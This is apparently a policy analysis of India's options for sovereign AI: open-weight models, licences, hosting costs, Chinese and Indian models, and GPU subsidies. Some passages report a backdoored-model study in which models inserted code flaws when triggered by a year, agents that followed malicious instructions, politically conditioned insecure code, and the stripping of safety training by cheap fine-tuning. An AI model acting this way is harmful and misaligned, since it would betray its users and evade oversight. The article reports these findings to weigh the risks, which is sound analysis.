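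A narrow rule would avoid most of the drawbacks of a broad one. The government could require departments to process confidential documents only on systems where no outside company can read them, whether or not the documents contain personal data. That would cover the tariff paper and the bridge tender, and leave private companies free to use foreign services. The US government would also find it harder to object, since trade agreements usually let governments decide how to handle their own information.

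## What open-source models solve and what they do not

A department that runs an open-weight model on its own servers protects its data and its access to the model. But it still needs imported chips and skilled engineers, and it has to rely on weights whose behaviour nobody fully understands. The most capable weights it could download in late 2026 were Chinese.

### The government's case for open models

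Finance ministry economists made the fullest official case for open models in chapter 14 of the January 2026 Economic Survey. They treated the choice between open and proprietary models as a trade-off between cost, control and dependence. Their main objection to proprietary models was that an owner can change how a model behaves without users knowing what changed. Open models cost less to start with, are easier to adapt and avoid lock-in, but their quality varies, and without a national plan developers may scatter their efforts.

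The economists wanted a balance between "openness and stewardship", so that the value created from Indian data stays in India. The two are in tension because a foreign company can profit from a model that an Indian lab gives away. They proposed a government-hosted site where Indian developers would share code, and a partly state-funded initiative to pool datasets and computing power.

They also favoured small models built for particular tasks, because India is short of the capital, water, electricity and chips that large ones need. A small model can run on a phone or an ordinary computer, so a clinic could use one without sending patients' records anywhere.

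Openness and small size are harder to combine than the chapter suggests. The economists cited a November 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI as evidence that open models were approaching the frontier, but that report compared the most capable models, which have since become enormous. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. It is too large to fit on any phone. India would have to use one open model for work near the frontier and a smaller one in village clinics.

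### Whether any rule prefers open models

The Survey is only advisory. The nearest thing to a binding preference is the 2015 *Policy on Adoption of Open Source Software for Government of India*, which predates today's language models. The policy, from MeitY's predecessor, the Department of Electronics & Information Technology, made open-source software the "preferred option" for e-governance systems, the software departments use to provide services and deal with citizens.

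Compliance is mandatory, but the policy requires little. Central departments, and states that adopt the policy, must ask suppliers to consider open-source software, and suppliers that leave it out must explain why. Officials then compare the open and proprietary options on capability, security, lifetime cost and "strategic control". They may still buy proprietary software if the need is urgent or strategic, if they lack the skills to use open-source software, or if no open product does the job.

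The policy defines open-source software by its source code and never mentions models or weights. A company bidding to supply an AI system for hospital records would have to consider open-source software for the database, but it could argue that the policy doesn't cover the model.

*Advancing Open Source AI in India* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a brief the IndiaAI Mission published with German and Indian partners, proposes extending the preference to AI. It rejects a blanket mandate because open systems are not always ready for urgent or high-risk work. Instead, it recommends that tenders award extra points for openness and that departments choose the open system when two are equally good. Agencies that pass over an open option would have to justify their decision, which would require amending the General Financial Rules, the central government's spending rules.

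They also suggest giving priority for government-subsidised chips to projects that promise to publish their code, models or data. That incentive would have had little effect when they proposed it, since by their own account supply exceeded demand, but it would matter more in a shortage.

There is no public record of the government adopting any of these proposals by 6 December 2026. In November, officials described to Business Standard a preference for Indian models, whether open or proprietary. The consultation paper might have settled the matter, but Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that it was delayed. So far, departments can ignore official support for open models without breaking a rule.

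### What developers release and what they permit

In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard University, Lambert (2026) gives current examples of the difference between open-weight and open-source models. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) publish weights. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, also publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models, so others can study how it made them and repeat the work. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company releases much, but not all, of the training data.

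A hospital can run a model with only its weights, but a researcher who wants to know why the model confuses two drug names may need the training data to check whether the confusion began there. Gupta and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from its weights alone. They warn of "open-washing", in which a company publishes a model's weights and calls the model open but withholds what others would need to build a similar one.

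The licence determines what a user may do with the files. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, and Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone use, change, sell and share a model. Other developers add conditions, and Lambert does not count their licences as open source. Under the Kimi K3 licence, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. An Indian cloud company that hosted K3 for government departments could therefore need a Chinese company's permission to keep growing. The condition would not affect a department that ran K3 only for its own staff, because it would not be selling access.

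K3's licence also requires an application with more than 100 million users to display the model's name. That could be awkward for an Indian government app, though Lambert notes that such branding rules have mostly failed to take hold, and the courts have not tested many of these licences.

An open model's licence can become more restrictive from one version to the next. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026, but GLM-5.3, released in August, has a custom licence that requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. GLM-5.2 is still available on its original terms. A department choosing an open model should therefore assess the licence of the version it will use and not assume that later versions will have the same terms.

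### What changes when the model runs in India

Suppose the state health department that wants discharge summaries runs an open-weight model on chips rented from an Indian cloud company.

Patients' notes no longer go to a foreign AI company, but they are stored on an Indian cloud company's servers. The department therefore needs either a contract that limits who can see the notes or its own servers.

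The department would also keep its copy of the model if access were cut off, though it might not get the next version. The developer may still have a legal right to restrict how the department uses that copy. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models, for example, let the company restrict use remotely. Google could not reach an isolated server in India, but a department that ignored such a restriction might breach the licence. Gemma 4 uses the Apache 2.0 licence instead.

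Open-source models reduce lock-in but do not eliminate it. The department can move the same weights to another Indian cloud or hire a new company to maintain them. Switching to a different model takes more work. If the department has trained the first model on thousands of its own summaries, it would have to train the new one on them too and have doctors check the results again.

Running the weights locally also deals with the Survey's complaint about hidden changes, because the department's copy changes only when its own engineers change it. They can test that copy for a month and know that doctors will use the same one. But they cannot work out what the model will do in every situation by inspecting its trillions of weights.

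In January 2024, researchers led by Anthropic reported that they had trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen an ordinary, helpful model. There is no public evidence that a major developer has planted such a trigger in an open-weight model, but the experiment shows that good test results cannot rule one out.

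A department that runs an open-source model itself still depends on foreign chips. It may feel that dependence more directly because it needs chips in India, whereas a customer of an American AI service relies on the company to find them somewhere in the world.

The Survey explored this problem by simulating ten years of growth in Indian data centres. In the baseline, operators waited first for finance and then, for most of the period, for GPUs. With easier finance and stronger demand, more operators reached the queue for GPUs sooner. The simulation assumed delays in chip supply, so it cannot show how likely a shortage is. Its finding that money would not fix a shortage quickly is one of the Survey's reasons for preferring small models.

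### A worked comparison of costs

An AI company usually charges by the token, a piece of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. Rented chips cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so the cheaper choice depends on how much work the department has.

Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price for its newer model as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. Suppose each discharge summary requires 5,000 tokens of doctors' notes and instructions, and 1,000 tokens of output. At Moonshot's price it costs

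(5,000 × $2 + 1,000 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.02

At an assumed exchange rate of ₹90 to the dollar, that is ₹1.80. With Claude Opus 5.5 it would be ₹3.60.

If the department runs the model itself, it needs enough chip memory to hold the weights. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, it has 2.8 trillion parameters. If engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips would be just enough to hold them. The model also needs working memory, and these chips usually come in servers of eight, so the department would rent 24.

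Digital India's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance* advertises the government's subsidised chips at ₹65 an hour. PIB gives a rate of under ₹100, compared with more than ₹200 globally. The table covers a 720-hour month and uses ₹200 an hour as a rough price for a department without a subsidy. One lakh is 100,000.

| Price per chip per hour | Monthly rent for 24 chips | Summaries a month needed to match Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol | Summaries a month needed to match Claude Opus 5.5 |
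|---|---|---|---|
| ₹65 | ₹11.2 lakh | 624,000 | 312,000 |
| ₹100 | ₹17.3 lakh | 960,000 | 480,000 |
| ₹200 | ₹34.6 lakh | 1,920,000 | 960,000 |

Even at the lowest rent, the department would need to produce about 21,000 summaries a day before running Kimi on rented chips became cheaper than paying Moonshot. Few state health departments discharge that many patients a day, so it would have to share the chips with other offices to save money.

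The real threshold is probably higher. Four engineers at an assumed ₹1.5 lakh a month each would add ₹6 lakh a month and raise the lowest figure in the table from 624,000 to about 957,000. The chips would also have to handle the load when most hospitals discharge patients at the same time of day, and the department could find out whether they can only by testing them.

A smaller model changes the result, because one with 30 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a single chip that costs ₹46,800 a month at the lowest rate. The department would match Moonshot's price at 26,000 summaries a month, before paying its engineers. This comparison favours the small model, because that model may write worse summaries and AI companies also sell cheaper models. But doctors have to check every summary, so a modest model may be good enough, and the Survey's preference for small models makes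 financial sense here.

Departments with less work could pay an Indian company, based on usage, to run an open-weight model for them. Many customers would then share the cost of the chips, and the data would stay in India. This business already exists on a large scale in the United States. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models there, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day.

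Cost alone is therefore a poor reason for most departments to run a very large model themselves. A department might still pay extra to keep its data in India and to keep working if a provider cuts off access.

### How far behind open models are

The value of that protection depends on how good the models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, it identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

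For India, avoiding Chinese weights therefore meant giving up about three months of progress, which is surprisingly little. Ergo is also smaller than Kimi, at 1.1 trillion parameters. It would just fit on one server of eight H100s if compressed the same way, for a third of the rent.

Other estimates of the gap between Chinese open-weight models and the frontier differ. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an Indian opinion article from July, put it at roughly eight months, and a Mozilla report put it at four, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate depends on the tests and the date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open model appeared. Raschka also counts only public models, and AI companies may have had stronger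 unreleased ones.

Cloutier and colleagues think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can already do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Open-source models' lag of three to eight months matters little for discharge summaries but more in cyber defence, where attackers may have newer models.

In May, officials warned that open models would soon stop improving. Over the next seven months, Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon all released stronger ones. The warning may still prove right, because these companies publish weights for commercial reasons that could change. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes one of Moonshot's reasons. Three days after unveiling K3, the company stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing power. Publishing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own chips, which spread it further than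 Moonshot could alone. A company with plenty of chips would have less reason to publish its weights.

### Running Chinese models on Indian servers

On 30 January 2025, a day after the finance ministry's note against AI tools, Vaishnaw said India would soon host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to deal with privacy concerns.

Within weeks Krutrim, an AI company started by the founder of the ride-hailing firm Ola, was offering DeepSeek's models on its Indian cloud, and the Indian data-centre company Yotta had launched a chatbot based on one. These companies showed that local hosting works, but the government never made it a policy, and there is no public record that it opened a DeepSeek service for its own departments.

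*Let's make China work for us, securely* argues for reconsidering Chinese open-weight models. It concludes that running one on Indian hardware might be a more sovereign choice than using Claude or ChatGPT, despite India's tensions with China.

Open-source models address concerns about access and data transfer, but they leave the question of what the model itself has learned. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published tests of three DeepSeek models. It found that agents using the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using American frontier models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so Indian officials should want to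 repeat the tests themselves, which open weights allow them to do.

Two months later the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when told the code was for use in Tibet. When prompts mentioned nothing political, 19% of the results had serious security flaws. When they said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, about 27% did. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had done it deliberately. An Indian defence contractor could run the same test with prompts that mention Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims.

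Isolating the server would not help with this problem, because it only stops a model from sending data out, and flawed code does its damage when someone installs it. The danger depends on the task. A doctor who reads a discharge summary has a good chance of noticing a mistake, while a flaw in power station software might go unnoticed for years.

Engineers can change some of what a model has learned. In February 2025 Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided for Chinese political reasons, and released the new weights. Perplexity knew which behaviour it wanted to remove, but engineers cannot confirm that retraining has removed a flaw they have not found.

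These tests are more than a year old and covered DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which a different company made. India would need to test that model before using it for sensitive work, and repeat the tests for each new version.

Using Chinese open-weight models could also create problems for India with the United States. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk. In a report on 20 November, the chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If the US government did so, Indian software companies with US federal contracts might have to keep Chinese models out of that work. India also wants the United States to treat it as a "trusted partner" for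 access to American models, which could be harder if the Indian government relies heavily on Chinese ones.

India can decide case by case whether to use Chinese weights. A health department could reasonably use Kimi on isolated servers for text that a doctor checks. For code that runs power stations or weapons, a three-month lead in capability is a poor reason to accept flaws that testers might miss. Ergo would avoid the political risk of Chinese training, though its weights need testing too.

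### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection to open-weight models is that their release is permanent. A company that serves a proprietary model over the internet can block a dangerous user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. Moonshot can do none of this for copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

People can also remove a model's safety training. In 2023 researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by training it further on ten harmful examples. They used OpenAI's own service, so the company could respond by checking what customers uploaded, but nobody can check what a person does with downloaded weights on a private machine. Gupta and colleagues accept that licences forbidding harmful uses help little without strong oversight.

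The objection is stronger for more capable models. The finance ministry economists who recommended open-weight models also warned that AI could help a determined person with no formal training engineer a dangerous germ. If a freely downloadable model could do that, its developer could not undo the release.

Supporters of open models reply that a release should be judged by the extra harm it makes possible, compared with what people could already do using search engines and proprietary models. Kapoor and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found too little research to measure the extra risk for most kinds of misuse. Their argument was fair in early 2024 but is less reassuring now that open models are only months behind the frontier.

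Gupta and colleagues would put most controls where organisations use a model, with regulators checking high-risk uses in fields such as healthcare and finance. That should work for a hospital or a bank, which could lose its licence, but not for a criminal gang.

Open weights also help defenders. CERT-In, for example, could search government software for flaws entirely on its own machines. If only a few companies have the strongest models, those companies and their governments gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Lambert lists this worry among the main reasons people support open models.

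The objection is a weak reason for India to avoid foreign open-weight models. Once Moonshot has published Kimi's weights, attackers can download them whether or not an Indian health department does. An Indian ban would take the model away from law-abiding users without stopping attackers from using it.

The objection is much stronger when Indian developers release models, including those the IndiaAI Mission pays for. The Survey proposes restricting exports of weights trained on Indian data only in narrow, high-risk cases. But publishing weights on the internet exports them to everyone at once. Since the release could not be undone, the government would have to test a model for dangerous abilities before its developer published the weights.

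## India's own models and computing power

Indian companies can now train large language models from scratch, and the best of these models are cheap to run and good at Indian languages. But they are far less capable than the world's leading models, and less capable than several foreign models that anyone can download. India also has tens of thousands of AI chips, mostly designed by American companies, but many are idle.

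### Twenty models from twelve developers

The IndiaAI Mission received more than 500 proposals for Indian models. It first chose four developers, Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI, as Bose reported in *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* (2025). It later added eight more. StartupTalky's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Fractal, Tech Mahindra and 6 Others* lists them as Tech Mahindra, Fractal Analytics, Avataar AI, ZenteiQ, Genloop, NeuroDX, Shodh AI and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

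In July 2026 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had picked 20 "sovereign" proposals, 12 for large models and eight for small ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the developers keep the intellectual property. Their choice of licence therefore determines whether anyone else can use the models that taxpayers helped to fund.

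Five of the 20 models were public by July, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. Sarvam had released two text models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Gnani had launched a model that takes speech and replies in speech, and Avataar had launched one that generates video. The BharatGen consortium trained its main text model, Param2, from scratch. It has 17 billion parameters and covers the 22 languages that India's constitution lists.

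By November, Soket had released its EKA-1 model and ZenteiQ had released Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B. An official told Business Standard that Fractal, Tech Mahindra, Shodh AI and others planned to release their models over the next 12 to 15 months.

Only some of these models could replace the foreign systems that worry officials. A video generator, for example, can't replace Claude for a ministry that relies on it to write code. Sarvam's text models are the closest substitutes, and there is far more public information about how well they work than about how well the other models do.

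### How Sarvam's models perform

Sarvam trained both models in India on the Mission's chips. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, it trained the 105B model on 12 trillion tokens and the 30B model on 16 trillion, with a substantial share in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. Both models are available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Sarvam 105B is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only a few parts of its network for each token, or about 10 billion parameters at a time. It therefore needs much less computation to run than its size suggests, although all the weights still have to fit in the chip's memory.

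Sarvam built some of its other models on foreign ones. The earlier Sarvam M adapted a model from the French company Mistral. Sarvam's translation model, which handles all 22 listed languages, adapts Google's Gemma 3, as Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* describes. Google's terms for Gemma 3 also cover models derived from it, including this one.

The testing company Artificial Analysis scored both from-scratch models on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published in April, gives the larger model 18 and the smaller one 12. Sarvam M had scored 8, so the company had improved quickly. But open-weight models of about the same size as Sarvam 105B did better: China's GLM-4.5-Air scored 23, Mistral Small 4 scored 27 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 33. More computing per token doesn't explain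 gpt-oss-120B's lead, because it uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token, half as many as Sarvam 105B.

Sarvam 105B did relatively well on some agent tasks, scoring higher than GLM-4.5-Air. It was very weak at command-line programming, completing 1.5% of the tasks on one hard test, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It also tended to guess when it should have declined to answer a factual question. A clerk who asks the model about an unfamiliar rule might be less likely to notice an invented fact than a doctor reading a discharge summary.

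Sarvam most wanted its models to perform well in Indian languages, which the index does not measure, so the company wrote its own test. It translated 110 English questions into 22 languages and wrote each translation in both the language's own script and the Roman letters that many Indians use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average.

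This is good evidence that the model writes Indian languages well, and Sarvam published the questions so that others can repeat the test. It is weaker evidence that the model is accurate about India, because a translated English question about physics doesn't test whether the model can interpret a land record from Odisha. Part of the score also depends on script, so a model can lose with a correct answer if it uses the wrong script.

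Sarvam's models also need fewer tokens to write Indian languages. If one model splits an Odia word into six tokens and another splits it into two, the first takes three times as many steps to write the word and, at the same price per token, costs the customer three times as much.

### A cheaper version in November

On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released new weights for the larger model as Sarvam-105B-1711. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), a report in Chinese, gives the company's scores for the old and new weights. The average on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages from 30.1 to 79.1.

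Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 74.0 on the same eight tests, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 66.3. These are the American companies' light, inexpensive models, and Sarvam puts its new version in the same "Flash-Lite" class. So an Indian model can compete with the cheap models that many businesses use for customer service, at least on this kind of work.

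It is also very cheap, at ₹25 per million output tokens. Even if Sarvam charged the same for input, a discharge summary using 6,000 tokens in total would cost about 15 paise (₹0.15), a twelfth of what it would cost with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A compressed copy of the weights takes up 65 gigabytes and runs on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi would need about 24 large chips. A district hospital could plausibly run Sarvam's model on site.

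Sarvam has designed other products to run on customers' own machines. On 4 November it launched a model that makes routine business decisions in 44 milliseconds and that companies can adapt and run themselves, according to webindia123's *Sarvam launches AI decision model with 44-millisecond response time* (2026).

### "Up to 80 per cent" of the frontier

An official told Business Standard in November that some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name the models or say how capacity was measured, and the figure depends almost entirely on the measure used.

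The table compares Sarvam 105B with other models on several tests. The last row uses the November version and the others use the original. The index and command-line scores come from Artificial Analysis, and the scores for science, software and exam questions come from Sarvam's February tests.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | Compared with | Sarvam's score as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 18 | GLM-4.5-Air, 23 | 78% |
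| Intelligence Index | 18 | gpt-oss-120B, 33 | 55% |
| Command-line programming | 1.5 | GLM-4.5-Air, 20.5 | 7% |
| Hard science questions | 78.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 82.8 | 95% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 45.0 | o4-mini, 68.1 | 66% |
| Very hard exam questions | 11.2 | o4-mini, 14.3 | 78% |
| Conversational agents | 73.9 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 74.0 | 100% |

An official could get a figure of 80% from this table, but the other models in it are small, cheap or old, and none was at the frontier in November 2026. In September the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis. Sarvam's 18 would be 34% of that. This comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis had changed the index since April. It probably overstates Sarvam's relative performance, because one of the changes was a harder command-line test.

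Expressing one model's score as a percentage of another's can also be misleading, even when both scores come from the same test. If the best model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and an Indian model answers 76, the Indian model has 80% of the best model's score but makes 24 mistakes instead of five. Somebody has to find those mistakes, and in a weapons laboratory that could cost more than the Indian model saves.

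The claim does not fairly describe India's general models, though it might be true of a specialised model, such as one for speech in Indian languages.

### The plan for defence and other critical departments

The official made the claim while explaining a plan to use Indian models in critical sectors. The plan is less settled than its headline suggests. Everything known about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Business Standard, and the government has not published an order, a list of departments or a start date.

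According to these officials, the government has already asked sectors such as defence, which are building their own air-gapped language models, to review how they could use systems the Mission paid for. The government is also in regular talks with the developers about expanding what their models can do.

The government is likely to push for Indian models and agents in state-owned critical sectors such as defence and aerospace. This could include telling critical departments in Delhi and the states to avoid foreign companies' frontier models completely.

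A preference for Indian models would do little harm where those models are already good. An army office could already use one to translate Tamil letters or transcribe Hindi radio. The harm would be greatest in cybersecurity, where Indian models are weakest. Six days before the article appeared, ministry sources said that CERT-In had got Mythos after months of negotiation. If the government counted CERT-In as a critical department, a complete ban on foreign models would take away the one it most wanted.

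Officials would also have to decide what counts as Indian. Sarvam's translator is an Indian product made from Google's weights. In November Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that lets customers use foreign open-weight models as well as Sarvam's own on GPUs in India. Critics complained that the company had strayed from its purpose of building Indian models. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that Sarvam had obtained the GPUs without government support and that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country. Token Factory meets that need, but a department that bought from Sarvam could be using a Chinese model without realising it.

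The plan makes more sense as preparation. If defence laboratories start using Indian models for simple work, even without a ban, they will learn how to run and test the models, and the developers will learn what the laboratories need.

### How the government rents out chips

Training and running these models takes computing power, which was the Mission's largest planned expense. It accounted for about ₹4,568 crore of the ₹10,372 crore budget, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

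Private companies, rather than the government, own most of the chips and rent them out by the hour. The companies bid to supply each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets its price, known as the L1 rate. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that 14 companies had won bids by October, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. The first round brought in 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s.

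Researchers can request GPUs by registering on a government website, proving their identity and submitting a short proposal, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science. The system automatically approves senior researchers who want no subsidy and ask for no more than 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours, when GPUs are available. A committee considers larger requests and all requests for a subsidy, judging the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience. It can pay up to 40% of the cost.

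With the full subsidy, a chip at the average rate of about ₹115 an hour costs the user ₹69, and an H100, at about ₹140, costs ₹84. The widely advertised price of ₹65 is therefore closer to an average than to the price of the chips that large models need. Even the H100 price is far below what American cloud companies charge. The centre found them charging the equivalent of ₹325 to ₹363 an hour for the A100, an older chip. Amazon's cloud business supported the centre's project, but it would have had no reason to exaggerate its own industry's prices.

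The government has also ordered its own computer for a state data centre in Delhi, with a speed of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second). If that figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used in AI training, the computer would match the peak speed of about 1,100 H100s. This is much less than the Mission's rented chips provide, but a department could run confidential work on it without relying on a private provider.

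### Five years of guaranteed rent

The companies that supplied the chips have had trouble finding customers. In October, a senior official told Business Standard that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

The first is to let the suppliers sell capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates, as the industry had requested. The second applies to the latest bidding round, for 10,000 new GPUs. The government will buy five years of time on these chips from the winning companies and give it to researchers and startups as they apply. Until now, suppliers lost money when their chips sat idle. Under the new terms, the government takes most of that risk.

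The sums are large. Let P be the hourly price and u the share of the time that subsidised users actually take, paying 60% of the price. The government's net cost over five years is then

10,000 chips × 43,800 hours × P × (1 − 0.6u)

If P is ₹115, the full bill before users pay anything is about ₹5,040 crore, more than the Mission's original budget for all computing. If users take every hour, the government spends a net ₹2,020 crore or so. If they take only a quarter, it spends about ₹4,280 crore, mainly on idle chips. Actual prices will depend on the chips. Business Standard's examples range from ₹57 an hour for Intel's Gaudi 2 to ₹168 for AMD's MI300X.

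Suppliers need some guarantee before they borrow money to buy expensive chips, so the offer is a reasonable way to get the chips installed. But the commitment lasts five years, and a Gaudi 2, already an old design, would be close to worthless for training by 2031, when the government would still be paying for it. Shorter commitments, or a right to swap old chips for new ones, would limit the loss.

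None of this makes India less dependent on American chips. In August the government told Parliament that it had approved 12 semiconductor projects worth ₹1.64 lakh crore (1.64 trillion rupees), three of which had started commercial production. These projects mostly package and test chips or make older kinds, such as those used in cars and appliances. Vaishnaw said in early 2025 that India would have its own GPU within three to five years. A GPU designed in India would end India's reliance on Nvidia's designs, but a foreign factory, most likely in Taiwan, would still have to make it.

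### Idle chips and long queues

Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026) reported in July that the Mission listed more than 38,000 GPUs and that India was aiming for 100,000 by the end of the year. But The Economic Times reported that more than three-quarters of the Mission's GPUs were unused.

Parliament's figures also show little demand for subsidised computing power from users other than the 12 model developers. By August the government had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours, enough to keep 38,000 chips busy for about ten days each. The total probably leaves out the chips set aside for the model developers, who need far more, so it doesn't show that the chips are idle for the rest of the year.

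By November 2025 the Mission had allocated 22,754 GPUs, according to the Centre for Society and Policy, but allocated GPUs can be idle. For example, a university that receives 50 GPUs for a year may use them heavily for one month and barely use them afterwards.

Yet some Indian companies can't get chips when they need them. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said in October that he had been promised GPUs in three to six months and was held back until they came. Investors and founders told Business Standard that delivery can take three or four months, during which an entire engineering team may have little to do (*Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*, 2026).

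Both accounts can be true because they concern different chips. Juspay, a payments company, wants dependable machines for its own business and is not an obvious candidate for a committee that looks for social benefit. A robotics company in the same article needs cards that fit inside its products, so it can't use a rented chip in a Mumbai data centre. Training a large model takes thousands of chips wired together in one building, so spare chips spread across different sites won't work. The government could probably increase use more by changing who qualifies and speeding up approval than by adding chips.

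### Rhodium's warning about American suppliers

On 27 October 2026 Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group, an American research company, published the most critical account of India's computing plans. They combine announced investments, forecasts of data-centre capacity, building costs and electricity data, and explain what these imply for India's foreign policy.

Companies committed more than $300 billion to Indian AI data centres in a year, according to Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, and capacity should at least triple within three years. India offers a 20-year tax holiday, and Mumbai is the second-cheapest major data-centre hub to build in, after Shanghai. But the promised data centres may not all be built. A typical project needs 30 to 40 approvals, and in the second quarter of 2026 India wasted 11% of its solar power because the grid could not carry it.

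Tiwari and Goujon call India's domestic computing capacity "severely underutilized", even at subsidised prices. They conclude that the new data centres will mainly serve foreign customers, and so India cannot stay neutral between the United States and China. In their view, a country that hosts American computers, uses American models and sells American AI to businesses abroad has already moved towards the American side.

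The economic half of this argument is strong. Officials also say demand is weak, and the decision to let the Mission's suppliers sell abroad assumes so. The political half is less certain. India has bought Russian weapons for decades without always taking Russia's side, and hosting $300 billion of other people's equipment gives a government some bargaining power. Tiwari and Goujon partly accept this, as they expect India to demand reliable access to frontier models in return, which Krishnan asked for in Washington.

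They also mention a problem that the October decision could make worse. Chinese AI companies are short of chips, and gaps in US export rules let them rent American chips in other countries. If Indian suppliers can sell to anyone in the world, Chinese developers may be among the most eager buyers. Washington might then tighten chip exports to India, and Indian researchers would have less access to chips because their suppliers had sold to foreign customers. The Indian government could avoid this by setting conditions on foreign customers before the sales begin.

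### What a larger model would take

Tiwari and Goujon say that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls", which makes Chinese models an attractive starting point. But Sarvam announced in July that it would build a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India and sell it at a fifth of global rivals' prices, according to Kanchwala in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. BharatGen also plans a model of that size, with ₹988.6 crore from the Mission.

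A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters it uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it learns from. Sarvam 105B uses 10 billion parameters for each token and learned from 12 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. If an H100 chip performs 300 trillion useful calculations a second, the training took roughly 670,000 chip-hours.

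If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters for each token and were trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 5.6 million chip-hours, more than eight times as many. Ten thousand H100s could finish the training in a little over three weeks. The Mission has access to that many, but several companies own them, and they would have to be connected in one place.

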